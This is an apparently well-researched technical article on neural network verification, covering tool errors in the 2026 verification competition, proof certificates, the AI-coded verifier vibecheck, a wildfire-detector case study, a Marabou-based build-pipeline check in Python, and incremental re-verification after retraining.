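Calls to the mathematical library caused many of the wrong answers. C programs call functions such as the exponential without containing their code, so the verifier has to make assumptions about what those functions return. When the team added the source code of one such library, CBMC and Pinaka lost almost all their wrong answers on the affected programs and kept nearly all the correct ones. CPAchecker and PeSCo also answered more often with that code, but most of their answers were wrong.

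The team also ran old versions of ESBMC on the benchmark, and one of them gave 295 wrong answers because of a fault in a proof method unrelated to neural networks. ESBMC's developers found the fault only after the release of the first NeuroCodeBench, and the 2024 version made no errors. The 2025 version solved more programs (231) but got ten wrong. The 2026 version again made no errors but solved only 114.

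### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Verifiers built for neural networks have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues list incorrect results for eight of the 13 entrants:

| Tool | Incorrect results | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 in safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 in safeNLP, 8 in SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 in safeNLP, 4 in three others |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
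| ACT | 10 | 7 on slanted digits, 3 in ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The organisers count a missing or invalid counterexample as an incorrect result, so this table mixes false proofs with much less serious faults. Agate's developer mentions a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples. That bug could explain the totals on many benchmarks. In safeNLP, for instance, 662 of the 1,080 properties are false, and Agate lost points on 661 tasks. But the bug may not explain all the lost points. On the power-grid benchmark, Agate lost points on 15 tasks, although α,β-CROWN found only six counterexamples and proved 62 of the other 63 properties.

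None of the other teams explains its errors in its tool description. NeuralSAT proved 390 of the 418 true properties in safeNLP, so at most 28 of its 86 errors there were on true properties, and at least 58 were on tasks where a counterexample exists. On each of those tasks, NeuralSAT either claimed a false proof or returned an input that failed the check, but the totals don't show which.

The scoring rules can't catch every false proof, because a tool loses points for one only if another tool supplies a working counterexample. SobolBox earned points for 204 unsat answers and lost points on only two tasks, even though its unsat answers come from sampling, which can't prove that no violation exists. On the image-generation benchmark, it got credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool.

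### Tests with known answers

SAT ReLU is one of two benchmarks in the competition that exist mainly to expose unsound verifiers. It turns 100 logic puzzles into networks, with a translation based on the one used to prove that verification is NP-complete. Half the puzzles have a solution, and the designer knows which ones. The verifiers Agate, SuperSimple and CORA lost points on this benchmark. Rounding may have contributed, because the tasks have no margin. One output has to reach its maximum of exactly 1 while the other stays at its minimum of exactly 0.

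SoundnessBench contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that the usual attacks are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN's developers designed the benchmark, and α,β-CROWN found 45 of the counterexamples. SuperSimple, which relies on projected gradient descent to find counterexamples, found none. α,β-CROWN also proved 14 properties, but it gave an incorrect result on the one remaining task, its only error in the competition.

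The organisers don't yet use these known answers for scoring, though they plan to consider it.

### When does a counterexample count?

Rounding also makes counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that were outside the limits by a small tolerance, which in effect changed the property being checked. Suppose the tent-shaped network must satisfy y ≤ 0.3 for x between −1 and 0.3. The property is true, since y equals x on the rising part. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, x = 0.30005 would pass as a valid input, and its output is above 0.3. Under those rules, one tool could correctly prove the property while another correctly refuted it.

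Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet the stated limits exactly. The organisers run the network on that input in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU and compare the output with the requirement. If the output breaks the requirement with no tolerance applied, the counterexample is correct and overrules any claimed proof. If the output falls short of breaking the requirement by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but other tools keep their points for a proof.

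The results contain at least one such conflict. α,β-CROWN answered all 50 tasks in a cruise control benchmark, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. PyRAT got credit for 17 counterexamples, so at least one contradicts a proof by α,β-CROWN, yet neither tool lost points. Under the rules, this should happen only when the output is within the tolerance. The property may hold in exact arithmetic and fail only through rounding, or the proof may be wrong by a tiny amount. ONNX Runtime can't determine which, because it also rounds.

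### Proving the verifier correct

Another way to deal with bugs is to prove that the verifier itself works. Davis and colleagues did this for one component of VERAPAK, a verifier written in Python. The component splits a box of inputs into smaller boxes, which VERAPAK then checks separately. If the smaller boxes left a gap, VERAPAK could miss a counterexample there.

The team rewrote VERAPAK's splitting algorithm in Dafny, a language whose compiler uses Z3 to check proofs about programs. They proved that the algorithm splits boxes correctly and that the search always ends. The rest of VERAPAK, including the external tools that check each box, needs its own guarantees.

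The proof is also about real numbers, while the Python code uses floating point. If we follow the same steps in Python to split the range from 0 to 1 into tenths, the sixth part ends at 0.6 and the seventh starts at 0.6000000000000001. No floating-point number lies in this gap, so the search misses no input that Python could represent, but the theorem that the parts fit together exactly doesn't hold for the Python code. Davis and colleagues therefore also test the code on many generated inputs and check that the results meet the conditions they proved in Dafny.

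### Proofs that another program can check

Checking a single answer is easier than proving a whole verifier correct. A sat answer comes with its own evidence, the counterexample. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extends Marabou to supply evidence for unsat answers too, as a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

The certificate follows the case splits and must show that each final case has no solution. Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities, guarantees a short proof. If a set of linear equations and bounds on the variables has no solution, we can multiply the equations by suitable numbers and add them to get an equation that the bounds rule out. The certificate only has to list those numbers for each case.

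For the tent-shaped network, suppose the verifier has shown that no x between −1 and 1 gives y ≥ 0.6. Writing f₁ and f₂ for the outputs of the two ReLUs, the equations are

(1) f₁ − x = 0, if the first ReLU is active
(2) f₂ − x + 0.5 = 0, if the second ReLU is active
(3) y − f₁ + 2f₂ = 0, always

If both ReLUs are active, the multipliers are 1, −2 and 1. Adding the multiplied equations cancels f₁ and f₂ and leaves x + y − 1 = 0. But x is at least 0.5 in this case and y is at least 0.6, so the left side is at least 0.1 and can't be zero. The full certificate has three cases:

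| Case | Multipliers for (1), (2), (3) | Resulting equation | Left side is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| First inactive | 0, 0, 1 | y − f₁ + 2f₂ = 0 | 0.6 |
| First active, second inactive | 1, 0, 1 | y − x + 2f₂ = 0 | 0.1 |
| Both active | 1, −2, 1 | x + y − 1 = 0 | 0.1 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, does the additions and compares the results with the limits. These steps don't depend on how Marabou found the multipliers. Real certificates also contain a justification for each limit that Marabou tightened.

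Isac and colleagues found that producing certificates on the ACAS Xu networks added 5.7% to the running time on average, and that checking a certificate was usually much faster than solving the original query. The method covers ReLU and other piecewise linear functions, but not curves such as the sigmoid. A certificate needs an entry for every case at the end of the search, so it becomes very long when a query takes millions of splits.

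Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could still make it accept a bad certificate. Cordeiro and colleagues describe another checker, written for the theorem prover Imandra, that uses exact arithmetic and can itself be formally proved correct, but it is slower. Even a perfect checker only confirms that the equations have no solution. If Marabou parsed the ONNX file incorrectly, or the device running the network rounds differently, the certificate will still pass.

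### vibecheck

Questions about bugs are especially relevant to vibecheck, a verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software written by telling an AI system what you want. It combines most of the methods that other verifiers use, including bound propagation, adjustable slopes for ReLUs, and branch and bound on a GPU.

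vibecheck came second in both tracks of the 2026 competition. In the main track, it solved 3,108 of 3,373 tasks, against 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, and Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect result for it. It also answered all 100 SAT ReLU tasks correctly. In SoundnessBench it found 39 of the hidden counterexamples, second only to α,β-CROWN, and made no false claim that anyone exposed.

This shows that an AI system can write most of a competitive verifier under expert direction. The 1,161 counterexamples that vibecheck found in the main track are also beyond reasonable doubt, because the organisers ran the networks on them. The evidence for its 1,947 proofs is weaker. For the 50 SAT ReLU puzzles without a solution, the correct answer was known in advance. For most of the others, the evidence is that no other tool found a valid counterexample. No other tool found one for SobolBox's 204 unsat answers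 either, and those were not proofs.

The benchmarks were also public before the teams submitted their tools, so vibecheck's developers could test it on them and fix any errors they noticed. It could still have faults that appear only with other kinds of network, as could hand-written verifiers. An older tool from the same university, nnenum, had 58 incorrect results, but comparing one pair of tools isn't enough to tell whether AI-written verifiers are more or less reliable in general.

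Certificates would provide much better evidence, because users could rely on a small checker instead of the whole verifier. Ladner and colleagues name proofs for unsat answers as a longer-term goal of the competition, which doesn't require them yet.

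## What does it take to use these checks in daily development?

When Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues at Maynooth University tried to verify their own neural network, they spent much of their effort getting the tools to run. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) describes their small robotic car, which finds the centre of a Lego road in its camera image. They wanted to prove that small changes to an image would move the predicted centre only slightly. They had already shrunk the images from 224 × 224 colour pixels to 112 × 112 grey ones, because they expected verifiers to struggle with anything larger.

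α,β-CROWN couldn't check this without modification, because the network outputs coordinates instead of a class. DNNV needed old versions of Python and NumPy, and the team could install only four of its verifiers. Two of those rejected the network's operations, one stopped with a generic error, and the fourth answered "unknown" after five seconds. NNV did run, but even for tiny pixel changes of 0.001, it could only place the horizontal centre somewhere between 9 and 107 in an image 112 pixels wide. The team took this as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes. It could also mean that NNV's bounds were loose.

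### Installation, licences and hardware

Some of these tools have become easier to install. According to Daggitt, `pip install vehicle-lang maraboupy` installs both Vehicle and Marabou on the Python versions that Marabou supports. The release notes from CAISAR (2024) describe a Docker image, a ready-made software environment, that includes α,β-CROWN. CAISAR 2.0 supports ONNX opset 13, so a developer may have to specify that opset when exporting a model.

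The yearly competition is another source of working installations. Ladner and colleagues require every team to supply scripts that automatically install its tool and any licences. They also published their evaluation platform, which anyone can run on their own server. For everyday use, α,β-CROWN's developers recommend their main version over the competition version.

The 2026 entrants differ in which outside licences they need:

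| Outside licence | Tools, with their place in the competition |
|---|---|
| None | vibecheck (2), Bright (7), n2v (8), SuperSimple (9), nnenum (11), SobolBox (12), Agate (13) |
| Gurobi | α,β-CROWN (1), for some benchmarks only; NeuralSAT (4); optional for ACT (10) |
| MATLAB | NNV (5), CORA (6) |
| Closed-source licence from CEA | PyRAT (3) |

Before choosing a tool, a company should check that the licence allows commercial use and covers its build servers as well as its developers' computers.

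The competition let each team choose between machines of equal cost. Ten of the 13 teams, including the top eight, chose a machine with a 24 GB GPU. A GPU helps most when a query needs many splits, so a query with only one or two varying inputs may not need a GPU.

### Settings that decide whether a tool finishes

*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), by the competition's organisers, warns that a verifier's performance can depend heavily on its settings, which are hard to choose without knowing the tool well. Teams may tune their tools for each benchmark, so a newcomer who uses the default settings may get worse results than those in the competition.

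Alberti's *Merge branch 'feature/michele/abcrown-config' into 'master'* added a sample α,β-CROWN settings file for ACAS Xu to CAISAR. With these settings, α,β-CROWN skips its first attempt to verify with bounds alone, processes 1,000 subproblems at a time, uses plain CROWN bounds, and takes at most 10 gradient steps to adjust α and β. Processing more subproblems at once uses more GPU memory, and more gradient steps give tighter bounds but take longer.

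Marabou has fewer settings to learn. Isac lists `--snc`, which divides a query among several processor cores, and `--branch`, which sets how Marabou chooses the next ReLU to split. The `--prove-unsat` option, which produces certificates, doesn't work with `--snc`.

*Cubing for Tuning* (2025) presents TACO, which chooses settings automatically. TACO divides a hard problem into smaller ones, compares settings on some of them and confirms the choice on others. For the vast majority of the Marabou benchmarks, it found nothing better than the default strategy. But when Marabou ran without dividing the work among cores, TACO's settings solved about twice as many problems in one family and more than halved the time in another family, whose networks have at most 20 inputs.

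The default settings are a sensible starting point. If a query times out, the first thing to try is switching from splitting ReLUs to splitting inputs, or the reverse. The best settings can differ even between queries about the same network, so it can also help to run two or three configurations in parallel and take the first definite answer.

### A case study: detecting wildfires from the air

veriFIRE is a project of the Hebrew University and Elbit Systems, an Israeli defence company, to verify an airborne wildfire detector. Amir, Freund and colleagues (2022), in *veriFIRE*, described the system and the first requirement they wanted to prove. Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, report the results of large-scale tests. Isac lists the project among Marabou's applications, but these tests used α,β-CROWN.

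The system has two networks. The first picks out suspicious regions in infrared images. The second compares an earlier and a current picture of a region, each 25 × 25 pixels, and outputs its confidence that a fire has started. The team verified only the second network, which has 92,481 weights and biases.

The first requirement is that a stronger fire signal must not lower the network's confidence. To test it, the team added a layer in front of the network that takes a single number s and computes

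background + s × fire pattern

The verifier then only has to consider values of s from 1 to 2, however many pixels the image has. The requirement compares each confidence with the one at s = 1, so a confidence that starts at 0.6, rises to 0.9 and falls back to 0.7 would still pass.

The second requirement concerns blur. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, but the sensor spreads its light over a 5 × 5 patch of pixels. The patch depends on four numbers: two for the fire's position within the central pixel, one for the sensor's blur and one for the fire's intensity. The network must detect the fire for every permitted combination of these numbers. The manufacturer's blur function contains operations that verifiers don't support, so the team trained another small network to imitate it and placed that network in front of the detector. The imitation's measured errors were below the sensor's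 noise level, but the team hasn't verified it yet.

| | Stronger signal | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers that vary | 1 | 4 |
| Proved | 1,134 | 548 |
| Counterexample | 877 | 212 |
| Timeout | 0 | 1,251 |
| Average time per proof | 237 seconds | 8,014 seconds |
| Average time per counterexample | 212 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Hardware per query | one CPU | one GPU |

(The paper gives the number of blur queries as both 1,698 and 2,011, but the results add up to 2,011.)

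In 44% of the samples, a stronger fire could make the network less confident. The paper doesn't report how much the confidence drops, and a small drop may not suppress an alert. The blur counterexamples are more worrying because the confidence in those cases falls below the alert threshold.

Each blur query had a four-hour limit. If every timeout ran to that limit, the experiment took about 6,200 GPU-hours, and 80% of that was spent on queries that never got an answer. The paper's overall average of 2,188 seconds per blur query leaves out the time spent on timeouts, because each one is counted as zero seconds.

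The engineers look for the backgrounds and fire patterns that cause the failures, then add similar training data and retrain the network. But Refaeli and colleagues say verification isn't ready for the standard development process, mainly because industrial models are often larger than this one.

### A check for the build pipeline

Many teams have a build pipeline, a set of automatic tests that runs whenever someone changes the code or the model. A verifier can be one of these tests if it has only a few properties to check and a strict time limit. For a credit-scoring model, three properties might be enough: the score stays within its official range, a higher income never lowers it, and tiny changes to the data of 20 chosen applicants never reverse a decision.

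The check should start with the cheapest tests. This version uses the tent-shaped network, y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5), and the requirement that y never exceeds a limit:

```python
import numpy as np
import onnxruntime as ort
from maraboupy import Marabou

FILE = "tent.onnx"
session = ort.InferenceSession(FILE)
name = session.get_inputs()[0].name

def run(x):
    batch = np.array([[x]], dtype=np.float32)
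    return float(session.run(None, {name: batch})[0][0, 0])

def check(low, high, limit, saved=(), seconds=60):
    # Old counterexamples first, then a quick search
    rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
    for x in [*saved, *rng.uniform(low, high, 1000)]:
        if run(x) > limit:
            return "violated", x

    # Then the verifier, with a time limit
    network = Marabou.read_onnx(FILE)
    i = network.inputVars[0].item()
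    o = network.outputVars[0].item()
    network.setLowerBound(i, low)
    network.setUpperBound(i, high)
    network.setLowerBound(o, limit)
    options = Marabou.createOptions(timeoutInSeconds=seconds,
                                    verbosity=0)
    code, vals, _ = network.solve(verbose=False, options=options)

    if code == "ERROR":
        raise RuntimeError("Marabou failed")
    if code == "unsat":
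        return "proved", None
    if code == "sat" and run(vals[i]) > limit:
        return "violated", vals[i]
    return "undecided", None
```

`check(-1, 1, 0.4)` returns "violated" without starting Marabou, because the random search soon finds an x between 0.4 and 0.6. `check(-1, 1, 0.6)` finds nothing by searching, so it calls Marabou and returns "proved". With a limit of exactly 0.5, the answer should be "undecided", because Marabou looks for y ≥ 0.5 and finds the peak, but the output there doesn't exceed the limit. For a real model, projected gradient descent should replace the random search.

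The team then needs a rule for each result:

| Result | What the pipeline does |
|---|---|
| Proved | Passes the model and records the property, the tool's version and settings, and a fingerprint of the ONNX file |
| Violated | Rejects the model and saves the input |
| Undecided | Follows a rule that the team has set for this property, and starts a longer run overnight |
| Error | Rejects the model, because the check didn't run |

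An "undecided" result needs its own rule. Counting it as a pass means a developer can get a bad model through by making it too large to verify, while always counting it as a failure means a slow server can block a good model. Allowing more time doesn't always help. Davis and colleagues point out that a verifier may keep returning "unknown" for a region on the boundary between two classes.

A sensible rule is to compare the result with the previous model's. If the pipeline proved the property for the old model but can't decide it for the new one, someone should investigate before release. If the pipeline has never proved the property, it can pass the model with a warning, but nobody should describe the model as verified. If people's safety depends on the property, an undecided result should block the release.

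The wildfire results can help teams choose time limits. For blur, finding a counterexample took 44 seconds on average, while a proof took more than two hours. A limit of a few minutes per change would catch many violations, and the proofs could run overnight. But for the signal-strength requirement, counterexamples and proofs both took about four minutes, so each team has to time its own queries.

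Every confirmed counterexample should become a regression test, which runs in milliseconds, needs no verifier or licence, and still works after retraining. In the code above, these inputs go into `saved`. If a counterexample instead exposes a mistake in the requirement, as some of the ACAS Xu results did, the team should correct the requirement.

Counterexamples can also serve as training data, as in the wildfire project. But once a network has trained on an input, passing the test on that input is weak evidence that it handles similar ones correctly. It's better to train on new examples of the same kind and keep the original for testing. The verifier then has to run again, because retraining may have moved the fault elsewhere.

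### After retraining

A proof applies to one set of weights. Suppose retraining changes the second bias of the tent-shaped network from −0.5 to −0.7. The output now peaks at 0.7 instead of 0.5, so the old proof that y never exceeds 0.6 doesn't hold for the new network.

After a network's weights change, the safe approach is to run every check again, but the verifier can reuse some of its earlier work. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) introduces IVAN, which reuses the way branch and bound divided the problem the first time. In one example, the verifier made four splits and calculated bounds nine times, once for the whole problem and twice after each split, ending with five subproblems it could prove. For the new network, IVAN can start with those five and skip the four calculations that settled nothing. It calculates the bounds with the new weights, so the result is still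 sound. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as starting over for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu. The old and new networks must have the same architecture.

*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, a tool that also changes the order, starting with the subproblems that looked most likely to contain a violation in the old network. In tests on 1,445 problems with pruned (some weights removed) or quantised networks, Olive was clearly faster than IVAN when a counterexample existed and about as fast when the property held. The gains may be smaller after retraining on new data, which can change a network much more than pruning does.

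Verifiers can also reuse learned conflicts, like those in NeuralSAT, from one query to the next. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues added this to Marabou in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026). They proved that a conflict remains valid if the network stays the same and the new query only narrows the permitted inputs or the outputs that count as violations. For example, a combination of active and inactive ReLUs that is impossible for x between −1 and 1 is also impossible for x between 0 and 1.

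They tested this on three tasks:

- *Finding how far each of 1,000 digit images can change before the classifier's answer changes.* The average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35 times. Marabou finished 185 images within the time limit instead of 160, so most still timed out.
- *Checking a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller by repeatedly splitting the input range.* The average time for 491 queries fell from 84 to 44 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92 times.
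- *Finding a small set of pixels that is enough to fix a traffic-sign classifier's answer.* The final sets were only slightly smaller, with 844 pixels on average instead of 849, but Marabou tended to reach small sets sooner.

None of this carries over to a retrained network. In the original tent-shaped network, the second ReLU can't be active while the first is inactive. If retraining changes the second bias to +0.1, that combination occurs for x between −0.1 and 0. A verifier that reused the old conflict without checking it would skip those inputs and could miss a violation. *MUC-G4* (2025) does use conflicts from an original network to guide the search in a compressed version, but the verifier must confirm each conflict with the new weights.

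Reuse can also take more time than it saves. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies templates, which are ranges of neuron values at a middle layer that the verifier has already proved safe. If a new query's values at that layer fit inside a template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. With a template after the second of seven layers, each match saves five-sevenths of the work. The total saving is about 43% if 60% of queries match, but only about 7% if 10% match, before subtracting the time to build and compare templates. That time can easily exceed a 7% saving. The match rate varied widely between networks and training methods. The paper's tool, FastCert, estimates the rate in advance and avoids templates that are unlikely to help, which made it 1.13 times as fast as an earlier template method.

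Another option, used in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, is to prove that the new network behaves like the old one. If the old network's output never exceeds 0.5 and the two networks' outputs never differ by more than 0.05, the new output never exceeds 0.55. This suits pruning and similar changes, which are meant to preserve the network's behaviour. It's less useful when the network was retrained to change that behaviour.

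### Languages, speed or specifications?

There is still little evidence of use outside research. Daggitt, one of Vehicle's developers, reports that the tool has 22 contributors from seven universities. Its reported users include a Schlumberger research group in Cambridge, the theorem-proving company Imandra and courses at the University of Edinburgh. Reported applications include a network intrusion detector, a drug-delivery system and a drone controller. But Daggitt doesn't describe the scale or results of the industrial work, and staff at one of the listed companies also contribute to Vehicle.

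Researchers disagree about what is holding adoption back. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that the field has concentrated on fast algorithms and treated languages and interfaces as secondary. One of them had made a similar complaint six years earlier. In the talk *Verification of Neural Networks for the masses* (Komendantskaya, 2019), she said that students and industry wanted verification but had no mature, easy tools. The Lego car supports this view, since three of the four verifiers that the team installed through DNNV failed in under a second, long before speed could matter. (Many authors of the Cordeiro paper build languages and verifiers themselves, so they have an interest in this argument.)

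The wildfire project is the best evidence that verification speed is the problem. The team had working tools, a precise requirement and an encoding that α,β-CROWN accepted, but 62% of the blur queries still timed out, and a better language wouldn't have changed that. Verification speed also affected the Lego car project, where the team reduced the images before trying any verifier.

Other researchers see writing specifications as the main difficulty. Bukhari and colleagues could require robustness only around particular images, which gives no real guarantee for new images. Refaeli and colleagues also call defining the properties to verify a central challenge. They could write useful requirements because they had a physical model of how a fire appears to the sensor, which most vision projects lack.

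These positions overlap. Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex, co-wrote both the paper about languages and the wildfire study. The main obstacle depends on the project. A controller with a few inputs in metres or degrees is often small enough to verify and easy to write requirements for, so better interfaces would help most. A camera system first needs better specifications, then faster verifiers to check them.

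This judgement relies on a handful of projects, all described by researchers. There seem to be no published surveys or interviews with developers about using neural network verifiers. *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025) interviewed four people about testing, debugging and repairing networks, but all four were academics, and only one mentioned industry experience. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) asked people in industry and academia what stops them from using formal verification more widely, but it covered software in general.
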